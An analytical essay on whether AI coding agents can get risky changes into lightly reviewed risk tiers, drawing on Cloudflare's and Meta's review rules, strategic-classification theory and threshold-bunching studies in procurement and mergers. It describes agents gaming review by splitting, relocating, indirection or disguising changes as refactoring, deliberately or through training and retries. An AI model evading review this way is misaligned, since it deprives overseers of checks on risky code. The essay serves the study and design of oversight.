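# Can AI agents evade static risk classifiers by splitting or relocating their changes?

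## How rules sort code changes into risk tiers

A static risk classifier is a fixed rule that assigns a risk level to a proposed software change from surface features, such as file paths, the number of lines or the author's identity, without working out what the change does. Software organisations use these levels, or risk tiers, to decide how closely to check a change before it reaches users. A correction to a help page might need one quick look, while an edit to the login code might need approval from two security engineers. Such rules are older than AI coding agents, which are programs built on language models that write, test and submit code with little supervision. The rules matter more now because people can no longer read everything that agents write. But an agent optimised to finish tasks might get risky work into a low tier by splitting, moving or rewriting it, whether or not the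 agent has anything like an intention to do so.

### From author to production

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly the path that a code change takes at most large software companies. The author of the change submits a diff, the set of lines and files that the change adds, removes or alters. (Meta also calls the whole proposal a diff, while GitHub calls it a pull request and GitLab a merge request.) The author explains the change and how to test it, and asks colleagues for a review. They comment, the author revises, and eventually the diff joins the shared code or the author abandons it. Automated tests run before release. Engineers then roll out the new code in stages, starting with a small share of machines or users, watch the logs, and undo the change if something breaks. Review is one of several safeguards, and it takes the most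 human attention.

Formal code review goes back to Michael Fagan's inspections at IBM in 1976, and its stated purpose has always been to find defects. Finding defects was still the main reason for review in a Microsoft survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers, cited in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025). But according to research gathered in *The End of Code Review* (2026), most review comments concern style, small improvements and questions about intent. One Microsoft group concluded that reviews there seldom catch deep logic errors and are mainly valuable for spreading knowledge of the code and keeping it maintainable. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents should take over inspection from people, so it has reason to emphasise these findings. Still, they suggest that when a change skips human review, an organisation may lose less bug-finding than its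 programmers suppose.

Human review worked because people wrote code about as fast as others could read it. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes how that stopped being true at the backup company Rewind, where an engineer with an agent can open as many as ten pull requests a day. Spelling fixes waited for the same few senior engineers as changes to the code that separates customers' data. Meta has reported steep growth in its code volume, and at the customer-service company Intercom, agents drive over 93% of pull requests in the two main codebases, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. The shift is less complete outside such firms, but it is widespread. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

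In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI review paid for that survey, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which drew on 239 practitioners, also starts from the premise that code is easy to produce while attention for reviewing it is scarce. Its respondents' proposals included routing changes to the right owners and asking for evidence suited to the risk. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) illustrates the usual form of risk-based review with a "fast lane" for an update to translated documentation and a stricter lane for a reworked authentication database.

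### The features that rules use

Rules most often sort changes by file path. On GitHub, a repository can hold a CODEOWNERS file that matches patterns of file names to code owners, the people or teams responsible for those files. As GitHub's *About code owners* explains, GitHub requests a review from the owner when a pull request touches a matching file, but it requires the owner's approval only if an administrator turns that setting on. If a line names several owners, any one of them can approve. When several patterns match a file, the last one applies, so a later line that names nobody can leave a subfolder without an owner even when its parent folder has one. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, because anyone who can edit it can change these protections.

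GitHub made a stricter version generally available in February 2026. Its *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the examples of sending every file ending in .sql, the usual suffix for database code, to the data team and requiring two reviews from the security team for authentication files. The database example is a file-type rule, which is a path rule that matches the end of the file name. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in which an approval from the company's AI reviewer can count toward the required number. Administrators choose the paths on which it may approve changes, and the feature is off by default. In a repository that requires only one approval, that list of paths can determine whether any person has to read the change.

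Some rules treat very small or very large changes differently. An older version of GitLab's *Getting your merge request reviewed, approved, and merged* exempted well-understood logic changes of fewer than five lines from the first of two review steps. Copilot would not review a pull request of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines until GitHub (2026) lifted the limit in August. Rewind sends anything above about ten thousand lines to a person, reasoning that no reviewer can hold that much in mind, and keeps this limit separate from its risk grade. North thinks size is a poor measure of risk for both small and large changes. A twelve-line database migration (a script that alters the structure of a database) can lock a table of fifty million rows and take the service down, whereas three thousand lines of regenerated client code may carry almost no risk. Intercom gives a smaller example, in which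 a one-line change to on-screen text contradicted a validation check elsewhere in the code. These examples show that size rules can misjudge risk, but not how often they do.

Other rules go by who or what wrote the change. Meta's review system, RADAR, first separates human authors from bots and then sorts the bots by tool. A codemod, a program that rewrites code by a fixed recipe, can get blanket approval once engineers have vetted the recipe, but each change from a codemod that uses a language model needs its own check. Meta also runs agents from stored prompts called runbooks, and a runbook must have a clean record over sixty days. Adams and colleagues point out that if two runbooks make identical changes, RADAR will block the one with a history of reverts (changes that engineers later undid) and let the other proceed. These rules use the source of a change as indirect evidence about the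 process that produced it. RADAR also uses a trained risk score and a language model that reads the code, so it is more than a static classifier.

PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning library, adopted a narrower version of the idea. Its May 2026 plan limited automatic approval to maintainers who already had approval rights over the files in question (PyTorch, 2026). By November, an AI reviewer was approving maintainers' pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Rules can also sort an agent's individual actions, as in the three tiers of the auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

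Many schemes combine features. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, by Bates at the messaging company Customer.io, describes a scheme that starts from the number of lines, files and components a change touches, and raises the risk level if the change affects authentication, encryption or permissions.

### Cloudflare's tier function

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet delivery and security network, has published enough of its rule to work through by hand. In Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from April, a short function decides how many AI agents review each merge request. It adds up the lines added and removed, counts the files, and checks whether any path looks security-sensitive. Then it applies these tests in order and stops at the first that fits:

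1. More than 50 files, or any security-sensitive path: full tier.
2. At most 10 lines and at most 20 files: trivial tier.
3. At most 100 lines and at most 20 files: lite tier.
4. Anything else: full tier.

Because the security test comes first, a one-line edit in a folder named `auth/` or `crypto/` gets the full set of reviewers. A change to between 21 and 50 files also goes to the full tier, however few lines it has, because neither lower tier allows more than 20 files. The summary table in Cloudflare's post omits this. In the simplified code, the 50-file cut-off has no effect, because any change that large would fail the two middle tests and reach the full tier anyway.

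| Tier | AI agents | Review runs, 10 March to 9 April 2026 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2: a coordinator and one general reviewer | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | 4, among them code quality and documentation | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | 7 or more, among them security, performance and release | 78,611 | $1.68 |

About 40% of the runs fell in the two lower tiers. Those tiers still get AI reviewers, though fewer, and Cloudflare says the system does not replace human review. A change placed in too low a tier therefore gets a less thorough automated review, which is a much smaller loss than in a system where low-tier changes skip human review altogether. It is still a loss, because the post lists the security specialist only for the full tier. For a short change, the file's path may determine whether that specialist runs, and Cloudflare sensibly assigns the full tier to any path that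 sounds even remotely related to security.

A separate filter removes what Cloudflare regards as noise before the agents read the diff. It drops lock files (which record the exact version of every outside package a program uses), copies of outside code, compressed web files, and files with a marker such as "@generated" in their first few lines. It keeps database migrations, even though migration tools often mark their output as generated, because somebody has to review changes to a database's structure. Lock files get no such exemption, although they determine which package versions a program installs. Rewind, by comparison, runs a reviewer for the risks in dependency changes.

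### Two kinds of error

GitLab says in a planning document, *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, that its product sets the same review requirements for a safe 50-file refactor (a restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged) as for a three-line change to critical authentication code. Teams can set up code owners to treat the two differently, but those rules match on paths, "not on semantic risk". A team that lists its authentication folder does get extra review for the three-line change, but the rule can't distinguish correcting a comment in that folder from removing a password check.

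Cloudflare's function gives a similar result on GitLab's pair of changes. It puts both in the full tier, the 50-file refactor because of its file count and the three-line change because of its path. If the authentication code were in a file with an unremarkable name, the three-line change would drop to the trivial tier and get two agents, while the harmless refactor would still get seven. Adams and colleagues write that static checks "cannot determine what a code change actually does".

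Two rates describe how badly a rule sorts. The false negative rate is the share of risky changes that the rule lets through to lighter checking. The false positive rate is the share of safe changes that it flags for heavier checking. Here are invented counts for 1,000 changes:

| | Full checking | Light checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe changes | 285 | 665 | 950 |

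The false negative rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and the false positive rate is 285 out of 950, or 30%. Of the 675 changes in the light column, only 10 are risky, about 1.5%, mostly because risky changes are rare. An organisation that judged the rule by its light tier alone would therefore see very few errors, even though the rule misses one risky change in five.

Tightening a cut-off usually reduces one type of error but increases the other. False positives take up reviewers' time, which everyone in the queue notices. False negatives go unnoticed until something breaks, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* treats them as the more serious danger of routing by risk. Both rates also depend on the changes being classified. If code authors start structuring their changes differently, a rule's false negative rate can change even if nobody edits the rule.

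### Four routes into a lower tier

Splitting divides one change into several so that each falls below a threshold the whole would cross. For example, if someone at Cloudflare rewrote 240 lines of help text in a few files and submitted them as three merge requests of 80 lines each, they would get three lite reviews instead of one full review.

Relocating a change means achieving the same effect through a file, directory or tool that the rule treats as safer. Suppose the design team owns a web page's code but nobody owns the site's theme file. A programmer can turn a heading green by editing either, but only an edit to the page sends the design team a review request.

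With indirection, the author leaves the sensitive code alone and changes something it depends on, such as a configuration value or a shared helper function. For example, if the billing pages print dates using a helper in a general utilities folder, editing the helper to print "March" instead of "Mar" changes every invoice, but no billing file appears in the diff.

A change that alters behaviour can also pass as refactoring. Meta's AI reviewer treats refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged as one sign of safety, so it may underrate the risk of a change that is falsely described that way. For example, a diff described as a tidy-up of a search page might rename twenty variables and, on one line, raise the number of results from 20 to 25.

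All four often happen for ordinary reasons. The shared helper is the right place to fix a date format. Splitting is standard advice. Google's *Small CLs* (CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a change) lets reviewers reject a change for its size alone and ask for a series of smaller ones. It says 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large. Intercom's review agent refuses to approve large pull requests and requires authors to break them down. An agent that splits its work may therefore just be following instructions. Size limits may also affect agents more than people, since *Agentic Much?* found that commits (saved sets of changes) made with an agent's help were larger than those made by humans alone.

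An unintended bypass happens when a risky change reaches a less-checked route although its author was not trying to avoid the check and may not even know the rule exists. In deliberate evasion, the author chooses the form of the change because it avoids the check. Both can produce identical diffs, so the code alone rarely shows which one happened. Better evidence would be a message or recorded reasoning in which the agent names the check and plans around it. Comparing the agent's work with and without the rule also helps, but it can only show that the rule affects the work, and an agent could have learned from feedback to make small diffs without planning to evade review. A single risky change does the same harm either way, but the remedy differs because a better rule may end an unintended bypass, while an author who is evading the check can adapt to that rule too.

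## What theory predicts about gaming a fixed rule

Strategic classification is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies rules whose subjects can change what the rules measure. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model and begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a child does at school, so a school could use it to choose pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy many that nobody will read. This isn't dishonest, but it makes the number of books a much weaker predictor of how well a child will do. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

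### The author's best response

The model is a game with two moves. First a designer publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects whatever it receives. Then the person being judged, who starts with features x, may swap them for other features x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the person picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

People the rule already accepts change nothing. Anyone else finds the lowest-cost x′ that the rule would accept, and moves there if the cost is less than 2, the difference in payoff between acceptance and rejection. The designer wants the verdict after the move to match the correct verdict on the original x, because the move doesn't change what the rule is meant to judge, just as buying books doesn't make the child a better pupil.

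A designer who knows how much it costs to game a rule can adjust the rule to allow for it. Suppose each book costs 0.1 in these units and the school wants families that own more than 100. A family gains by buying up to 19 books to get in, so the school sets the bar at 120. A family with 101 books buys 19 and gets in. A family with 100 would need 20, which would cost the full 2, so it doesn't buy them. The school admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but families that own between 101 and 119 books now have to buy more to get a place they already deserved.

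Hardt and colleagues prove that this works for separable costs, where each position has a score and a move costs the increase in score, or nothing if the score falls. Moves between positions with the same score are then free, so the designer loses nothing by using a single cut-off on the score. An algorithm can find a nearly optimal cut-off from labelled examples. With other kinds of cost, even getting close to the best rule can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case and most computer scientists doubt there is one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, there is no fast general method even for finding a rule that is better than the rules close to it.

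The result also assumes that everyone knows the rule, faces the same costs and responds perfectly, and that the designer knows those costs. Hardt and colleagues tested the last assumption on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs, then calculated how spammers facing the true costs would rewrite their posts. The algorithm still beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming. A rough estimate of the costs may therefore be good enough, although real spammers might not have responded as calculated.

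### When a rule about code can be gamed

For code, x is the change as its author would naturally write it, x′ is the version the author submits, and acceptance means skipping review. The cost is mostly the author's time.

An author can game a rule in two situations. In the first, two changes have the same effect on the software but only one scores above the threshold for review. Relocation, indirection and false refactoring all depend on such a pair. In the second, a change that scores above the threshold can be split into pieces that each score below it. Hardt and colleagues' model covers the first situation directly, but it needs an extension to cover splitting, because one change becomes several submissions and the rule scores each one separately.

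Whether an author would bother depends on the cost. Take an invented company where changes of at most 100 lines skip review, a review costs the author 6 hours of waiting and rework, and each extra piece costs half an hour. A 360-line change needs four pieces, so three extra ones, and splitting it takes 1.5 hours. The company could respond by lowering the limit:

| Limit | Pieces for 360 lines | Cost of splitting | Cheaper than review? | Largest change worth splitting |
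|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lines | 4 | 1.5 hours | Yes | 1,200 lines |
| 50 lines | 8 | 3.5 hours | Yes | 600 lines |
| 20 lines | 18 | 8.5 hours | No | 240 lines |

The last column follows from the hours required. Splitting a change into twelve pieces takes 5.5 hours and splitting it into thirteen takes 6, so splitting is worthwhile for any change that fits into twelve. An author willing to split can therefore change up to 1,200 lines under a 100-line limit.

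The 20-line limit deters the author of the 360-line change. It also sends every other change over 20 lines to review unless its author splits it, and most of those changes may be harmless. The company introduced the limit to save reviewers' time, but would now spend that time again. Copying the school's solution in full would make this worse. To be sure of reviewing everything over about 100 lines, the company would need a limit of 8, since twelve pieces of 8 lines make 96. A nine-line bug fix would then need either a review or a second submission.

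Coding agents change this calculation because they can make pieces quickly. If each extra piece took one minute instead of thirty, splitting the 360-line change under the 20-line limit would take 17 minutes. Even with a one-line limit, splitting would take 359 minutes, against 360 for review. Real code seldom divides that finely, because each piece has to build and pass its tests. Agents may also have less reason to avoid review, since waiting may set them back less than it does a person. Still, a limit that deters people may not deter agents, and a company with both kinds of author has no single limit that suits both.

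Splitting can also be an improvement because small changes are easier to read, which is why Google recommends them. But in this example nobody reviews any of the four pieces, so splitting doesn't bring that benefit.

### Scoring the effect instead

If a score depended only on what a change does, two changes with the same effect would get the same score however they were written, so moving or disguising a change would achieve nothing. Such a score would also resist some splitting. For example, one change might add a function that nothing calls, and a later change might add the single line that calls it. When each is scored against the code as it stands at the time, the first has no effect and the second has the whole effect. Splitting is harder to catch when the effect is gradual. Ten changes that each lengthen a timeout by one second might all deserve a low score, so the rule would need to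 judge related changes together, which is called aggregation, to catch the total.

No program can compute this score exactly. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a change will ever delete a customer's record. For any program P that leaves customer records alone, there is a change that runs P and then deletes a record. The deletion happens only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no program can do this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

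Any automatic rule that always gives a definite answer and uses more than one risk tier must put at least two programs with identical behaviour in different tiers. If it always gave programs with identical behaviour the same tier, it would be deciding a property of behaviour, which Rice's theorem rules out. In that sense an author could game every such classifier, including one that analyses the code in great depth.

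That sounds worse than it is, for two reasons. The theorem gives no hint of how hard such a pair is to find. Putting an edit in a different folder takes no skill, whereas finding an equivalent program that gets past a careful analysis may take a lot of work, so a better classifier raises the cost c(x, x′) even though it cannot make it infinite. The designer can also choose which way the classifier errs. A tool that flags everything it cannot prove safe has no false negatives, at least for the kind of harm it checks. All its mismatched pairs are then safe changes, and an author who rewrites a safe change until the tool can clear it has done no damage. The price is a high false positive rate. (Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Real memory is finite, but checking every state that a large program could reach is hopeless in practice.)

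### Keeping the rule secret

A company could hide its rule to make gaming harder, but secrecy can increase the rule's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) works out when this happens. In its model, a bank adopts a gaming-resistant rule of the kind that Hardt and colleagues designed and keeps it secret. Loan applicants guess at the rule from decisions they have seen, and respond to their guess. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate under secrecy minus its error rate with the rule published, so it is positive when secrecy increases errors.

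Secrecy can increase the bank's mistakes because a gaming-resistant rule sets a raised bar, like the school's 120 books, and relies on qualified people to make the effort to clear it. Applicants who misjudge the bar make too little effort, or the wrong kind, and the bank turns them down. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must increase mistakes overall if wrong guesses change the outcome for a share of applicants larger than twice the published rule's error rate. Each changed outcome either creates a mistake or corrects one, and secrecy cannot correct more mistakes than the published rule made, so above that threshold it must create more than it corrects. When fewer outcomes change, secrecy can increase or reduce mistakes, and in some of their examples it reduced them.

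They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending platform. Hiding the rule raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen only a few, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the published rule would have approved.

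For code, the danger is a limit that has been tightened to offset gaming but that honest authors don't know about. A secret 20-line limit would catch people who would happily have submitted smaller changes if they had known. Ghalme and colleagues' result gives no reason to avoid hiding an ordinary limit that hasn't been tightened this way, and hiding one may well help for a while.

Keeping the rule secret may not help for long. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from outcomes. A coding agent is well placed to learn a rule either way. Ownership rules often sit in a file in the repository where it works, and every change that skips review or gets held narrows the range of possible line limits. An occasional contributor might never work out a hidden limit, but an agent that submits hundreds of changes and records the results probably would.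 *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues for adding the risk of an audit to the theory, and audits can deter even an author who knows the rule.

### Training the rule to expect manipulation

Another response is to assume that people will learn the rule and to design it around their reaction. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Their app recorded how people used their phones, much as some lenders' apps do to set credit limits. In the first stage, they paid participants to change one randomly chosen behaviour at a time, for instance 12 shillings for each incoming call, and measured how much each behaviour changed. They used the results to estimate the cost c(x, x′), which Hardt and colleagues had assumed the designer would know. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing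 messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones.

In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some faced a standard statistical rule and others a rule that allowed for the measured costs. The researchers gave some participants the exact formula and a calculator to explore it. They told the rest only what the app was trying to guess. The figures below are the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, pooled across all the traits it tried to guess.

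| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that expects manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, which anticipates manipulation, had a 9.3% higher error when disclosed than the standard rule had when hidden, so it avoided more than half of the increase from disclosure. Hiding the formula worked well here, but participants had little chance to learn it. Those who weren't shown it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

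The robust rule puts less weight on whatever is easy to fake. To predict income, it gave texts sent almost three quarters less weight than the standard rule did, and texts received none. This made it more accurate than the standard rule on people who were trying to influence it, but less accurate on people who weren't.

Many companies simply retrain a rule after people have adapted to it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a case chosen to show how badly it can go. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining once cut the error in use to about 1,500, but retraining again returned it to 4,200. The error was still swinging this way after a thousand rounds, although each new rule fit its own training data well. The robust rule's error in use was about 7. In a similar simulation in an earlier version of the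 work, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), retraining on all past data approached the robust rule, but only after more than a thousand published revisions. A company that adjusts its line limit each quarter, using only the last quarter's faulty changes, could see similar swings.

A similar method for code would give little weight to line counts and file locations, and more to features that take time or real work to change. Meta's requirement that a stored prompt have a clean record over sixty days is an example. Measuring how hard each feature is to manipulate would be more difficult than in Kenya, though, since a new model could make last month's estimates worthless. The difficulty also differs between authors. According to the 2020 version, if everyone found manipulation equally easy, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount and the rule would predict as well as before.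 Accuracy suffers because some people are better at manipulation, and in Kenya the most able tenth found it at least twice as easy as the least able tenth. In my invented company the gap between a person and an agent was thirtyfold. Line count there would not distinguish a person's complete 90-line change from a 90-line quarter of an agent's larger one.

### Gaming without intent

Hardt and colleagues' model describes where a perfect maximiser would end up, but an agent can get there without planning anything. Any process that keeps the changes the rule accepts and discards the rest will move towards the same outcome.

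Training could be such a process. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose the reward is higher the sooner a change is merged, and changes under 100 lines merge in minutes while longer ones wait a day for a reviewer. Training will then favour small diffs, whether or not the model represents the review limit. The habit might even persist in a repository that has no limit. If it did, comparing the agent's work with and without the rule would show no difference, even though the rule had caused the habit.

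An agent can game a fixed rule through retries alone, without any training. If it is told to keep going until its change goes through, it will try another version each time one is held. If each version of a risky change had a 20% chance of passing, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five passed (1 − 0.8⁵). This assumes that the attempts are independent, which overstates the risk when every version has the feature that the rule looks for. A fixed rule also gives the same diff the same result every time, so a retry can help only if it changes something the rule measures. Sometimes the new version really is safer, which is the result the rule is meant to produce.

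The selection can also happen outside the agent. A company that compares several agents and keeps the one with the most merged changes may be choosing the one whose habits happen to suit its rule, even if neither the company nor the agent intended this. Gaming of a line limit, whether planned or not, should leave the same pattern in the records, with more changes than expected just below the limit and fewer just above it. Economists have looked for this pattern among people and firms at legal thresholds.

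## How people and firms behave at fixed thresholds

Economists call a pile-up of cases just below a limit "bunching". They measure it by comparing the number of cases there with the number they would expect without the limit. The expected number is hard to determine because nobody can observe it. A Czech reform of July 2006 shows how to estimate it, since the limit took effect on a known date and earlier records survive.

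The reform let public officials skip the open auction for construction work estimated at up to 20 million crowns (about $1 million) and instead invite at least five firms of their choosing. The public body's own engineers made the estimate, under cost guidelines that nobody enforced, and firms could bid above it. Goods and services had similar, lower limits. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied how officials used this freedom, using data on more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. Palguta (2016), in *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules*, describes the method in full.

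### Measuring the spike

Palguta and Pertold grouped the construction contracts by estimated value into bars 250,000 crowns wide. They fitted a smooth curve to the heights of the bars, ignoring the three bars just below the limit. The curve's height at those three bars gives the expected number of contracts, and any contracts above that number are excess. They did the same for services and goods.

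| | Excess contracts just below the limit | Actual number as a multiple of the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 4.1 |
| Services | 501 | 2.0 |
| Goods | 282 | 1.7 |

Together the excess comes to 1,364 contracts, or 11% of all those that went through the new procedure.

A smooth curve may be the wrong comparison, though, because 20 million is a round number, and contracts tended to cluster near whole millions of crowns even before the reform. So Palguta and Pertold made a second estimate using the pre-reform pattern instead of the curve. The estimated effect was smaller but still large. In the bar nearest the limit, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. They also considered whether the government had begun to need more projects of about that size. If so, the spike should have moved up with building costs, but it was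 still at 20 million in 2010.

The reform also changed which companies won contracts. Some Czech companies had shares that belonged to whoever held the certificate, so nobody could trace their owners. After the reform, such a company was about three times as likely as before to win a construction contract just below the limit, although the increase was only about 3 percentage points. Hidden ownership can conceal an official's stake in a supplier, but it doesn't prove that a contract was corrupt.

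### Splitting, shrinking and mislabelling

Officials could have produced this spike by splitting one project into several, shrinking it by buying or paying less, or mislabelling it by recording a lower estimate for the same work. Shrinking creates the kind of smaller project the exemption was intended for, while splitting and mislabelling leave the work unchanged.

The Czech study cannot separate the three. Palguta and Pertold suspect that officials set the estimates too low, because bunching was weakest for goods, whose prices are the easiest to check. Just below the limit, prices as a share of the estimate were also about 9 percentage points higher for anonymously owned builders than for other firms. Low estimates would produce that gap, but so would overcharging by the builders.

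Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, distinguished splitting contracts from shrinking them to fit under a limit, using Colombian contracts from 2018 to March 2024. Colombia sets these limits by budget bracket, so two public bodies with nearly equal budgets can face different limits. In 2019, the lowest limit was $7,112 for one bracket and $11,000 for the next. Shrinking contracts lowers their total value without changing their number, while splitting them raises the number, and the missing large contracts may come from far above the limit. Ivars and Olave Cruz also looked directly for splitting by searching for contracts from the same body with a similar type, date, value and duration.

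Officials mostly shrank contracts at the lower limit and seem mostly to have split them at the higher one. Mislabelling looks unlikely at the lower limit, because the gap between the estimate and the final payment was no bigger for manipulated contracts than for others. Ivars and Olave Cruz attribute the difference between the two limits to the fixed cost of running each auction, which makes splitting worthwhile only when each piece is fairly large.

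US federal purchasing shows a different mix of responses. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied contracts from 2006 to 2016, when the limit for simplified purchasing rose from $100,000 to $150,000. Contracts bunched heavily below the limit, and several checks suggested that splitting was not the cause. Agencies shrank some awards to fit under the limit and gave up other purchases altogether. After the limit rose, they signed over 4,000 more contracts a year. The limit applies to the actual award rather than an official's forecast, which leaves less room for mislabelling.

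Carril also found that contracts awarded under the stricter rules performed worse, and there is similar evidence from Italy. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) studied public works from 2000 to 2005, when officials had more freedom to choose bidders below limits of €200,000 and €300,000. Contracts that officials had manipulated to fit under a limit finished sooner, ran over budget less and went to financially sounder firms, though often to the same firms as before. A 2006 reform that moved the limits reduced the manipulation, and results got worse. Bunching estimates alone can't separate the three responses here either, but mislabelling was risky. A contract's estimated value was also the most that the public body would pay, so an official who set it too low might attract no bids.

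In Italy, ministries and the road authority, whose heads the government appoints, bunched their contracts, while municipalities and provinces, whose leaders face elections, did not. Coviello and colleagues think elected officials had more to lose from a scandal. Cavalieri, in *Third parties’ opportunism and renegotiations in public contracts*, likewise found less manipulation where political pressure was stronger. So a spike shows that people are responding to a limit, but the contracts in it may be better or worse than average. The Czech ones were perhaps worse.

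### Mergers below the notification limit

Firms can also respond to a limit by attempting things they would not have tried under scrutiny. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, US companies must tell the antitrust agencies about a planned merger above a certain size and then wait before completing it. In February 2001 the main limit rose from $15 million to $50 million.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares mergers that the change newly exempted with larger ones that still needed notification, and within each group it compares mergers between competitors with other mergers. An economic boom would raise both kinds, but mergers between competitors face the most antitrust risk, so they should rise more if scrutiny had been holding them back, and they did. *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) shows that average yearly notifications of deals in the newly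 exempt range fell from 1,732 in 1994 to 2000 to 5 in 2002 to 2011, while investigations fell from 160 to 12. The change led to about 324 extra mergers between competitors each year, or 235 if the comparison leaves out deals above $150 million.

Wollmann's design measures how many deals firms attempted, so it cannot show whether they split, shrank or mislabelled them. Wollmann did not look for a spike in deal values because negotiators like round numbers. The records held 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only 31 in four nearby ranges, each $100,000 wide. The Act also forbids firms to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification.

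Some firms apparently kept deals just below the size at which they must notify regulators. Since 2005 this limit has risen with the economy, so it is usually not a round number ($53 million, for example), and rounding is less likely to explain a spike in deals just below it. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the limit. The authors' earlier summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) reports that the spike moved each year with the limit. It did not appear among hotel and property deals, which never need notification, or at the figure that would become the limit a year later.

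The terms of these deals suggest a mixture of shrinking and mislabelling. Buyers paid less for the target company, but its managers often got something else in return, such as a job after the sale. Earnouts were also more common in the contracts. These are payments that depend on how the business does later, and a buyer has some discretion in valuing them.

If firms can manipulate a merger's value because valuing the target takes judgement, the manipulation should disappear when everyone can see the price. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, tested this with publicly traded targets and found no bunching below the limit. But after a merger just below the limit, the combined firm cut research spending and patenting more than after a merger just above it, and its market became more concentrated. These mergers were harmful, yet small enough to be exempt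 without any disguise, which makes them the closest match in this literature to an unintended bypass. Scrutiny was uncommon even above the limit. In 2020 the agencies investigated about 8.4% of the notified mergers within $50 million of it.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that Wollmann's measure of competition relies on industry codes, which are not the same as antitrust markets. Two pest-control firms in distant cities, for instance, share a code but don't compete. Evidence from kidney dialysis partly answers this objection, because patients have to use a clinic near home. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, dialysis mergers that were exempt from reporting concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care, while the agencies effectively policed those that were reported. *The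 Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* also links the 2001 change to more deals within the same industry, though the shift was towards larger deals, and manufacturing and services responded very differently.

Firms may also have become more secretive. Wollmann later found, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, that about 60% of mergers from 1994 to 2011 had no published price. After 2001, the number of mergers without a published price grew by nearly 50% relative to those with one. The agencies can still challenge an exempt merger if they hear about it, so firms have a reason to announce as little as possible.

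### Cash deposits

Splitting is easiest to see in cash deposits. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer who wants to deposit a larger sum in full without being reported can't misstate the amount, because the bank counts the money. The remaining option is to make several deposits that each stay under the limit, a practice known as structuring.

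Prosecutors at first had trouble identifying what crime people committed by splitting deposits to stay under the reporting limit. The duty to report lay with the bank, and if no transaction exceeded the limit, the bank had nothing to report. Some courts threw out such cases. Congress responded with the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which made it an offence to structure transactions to avoid a report, even if the money was legally obtained and each deposit would be lawful on its own.

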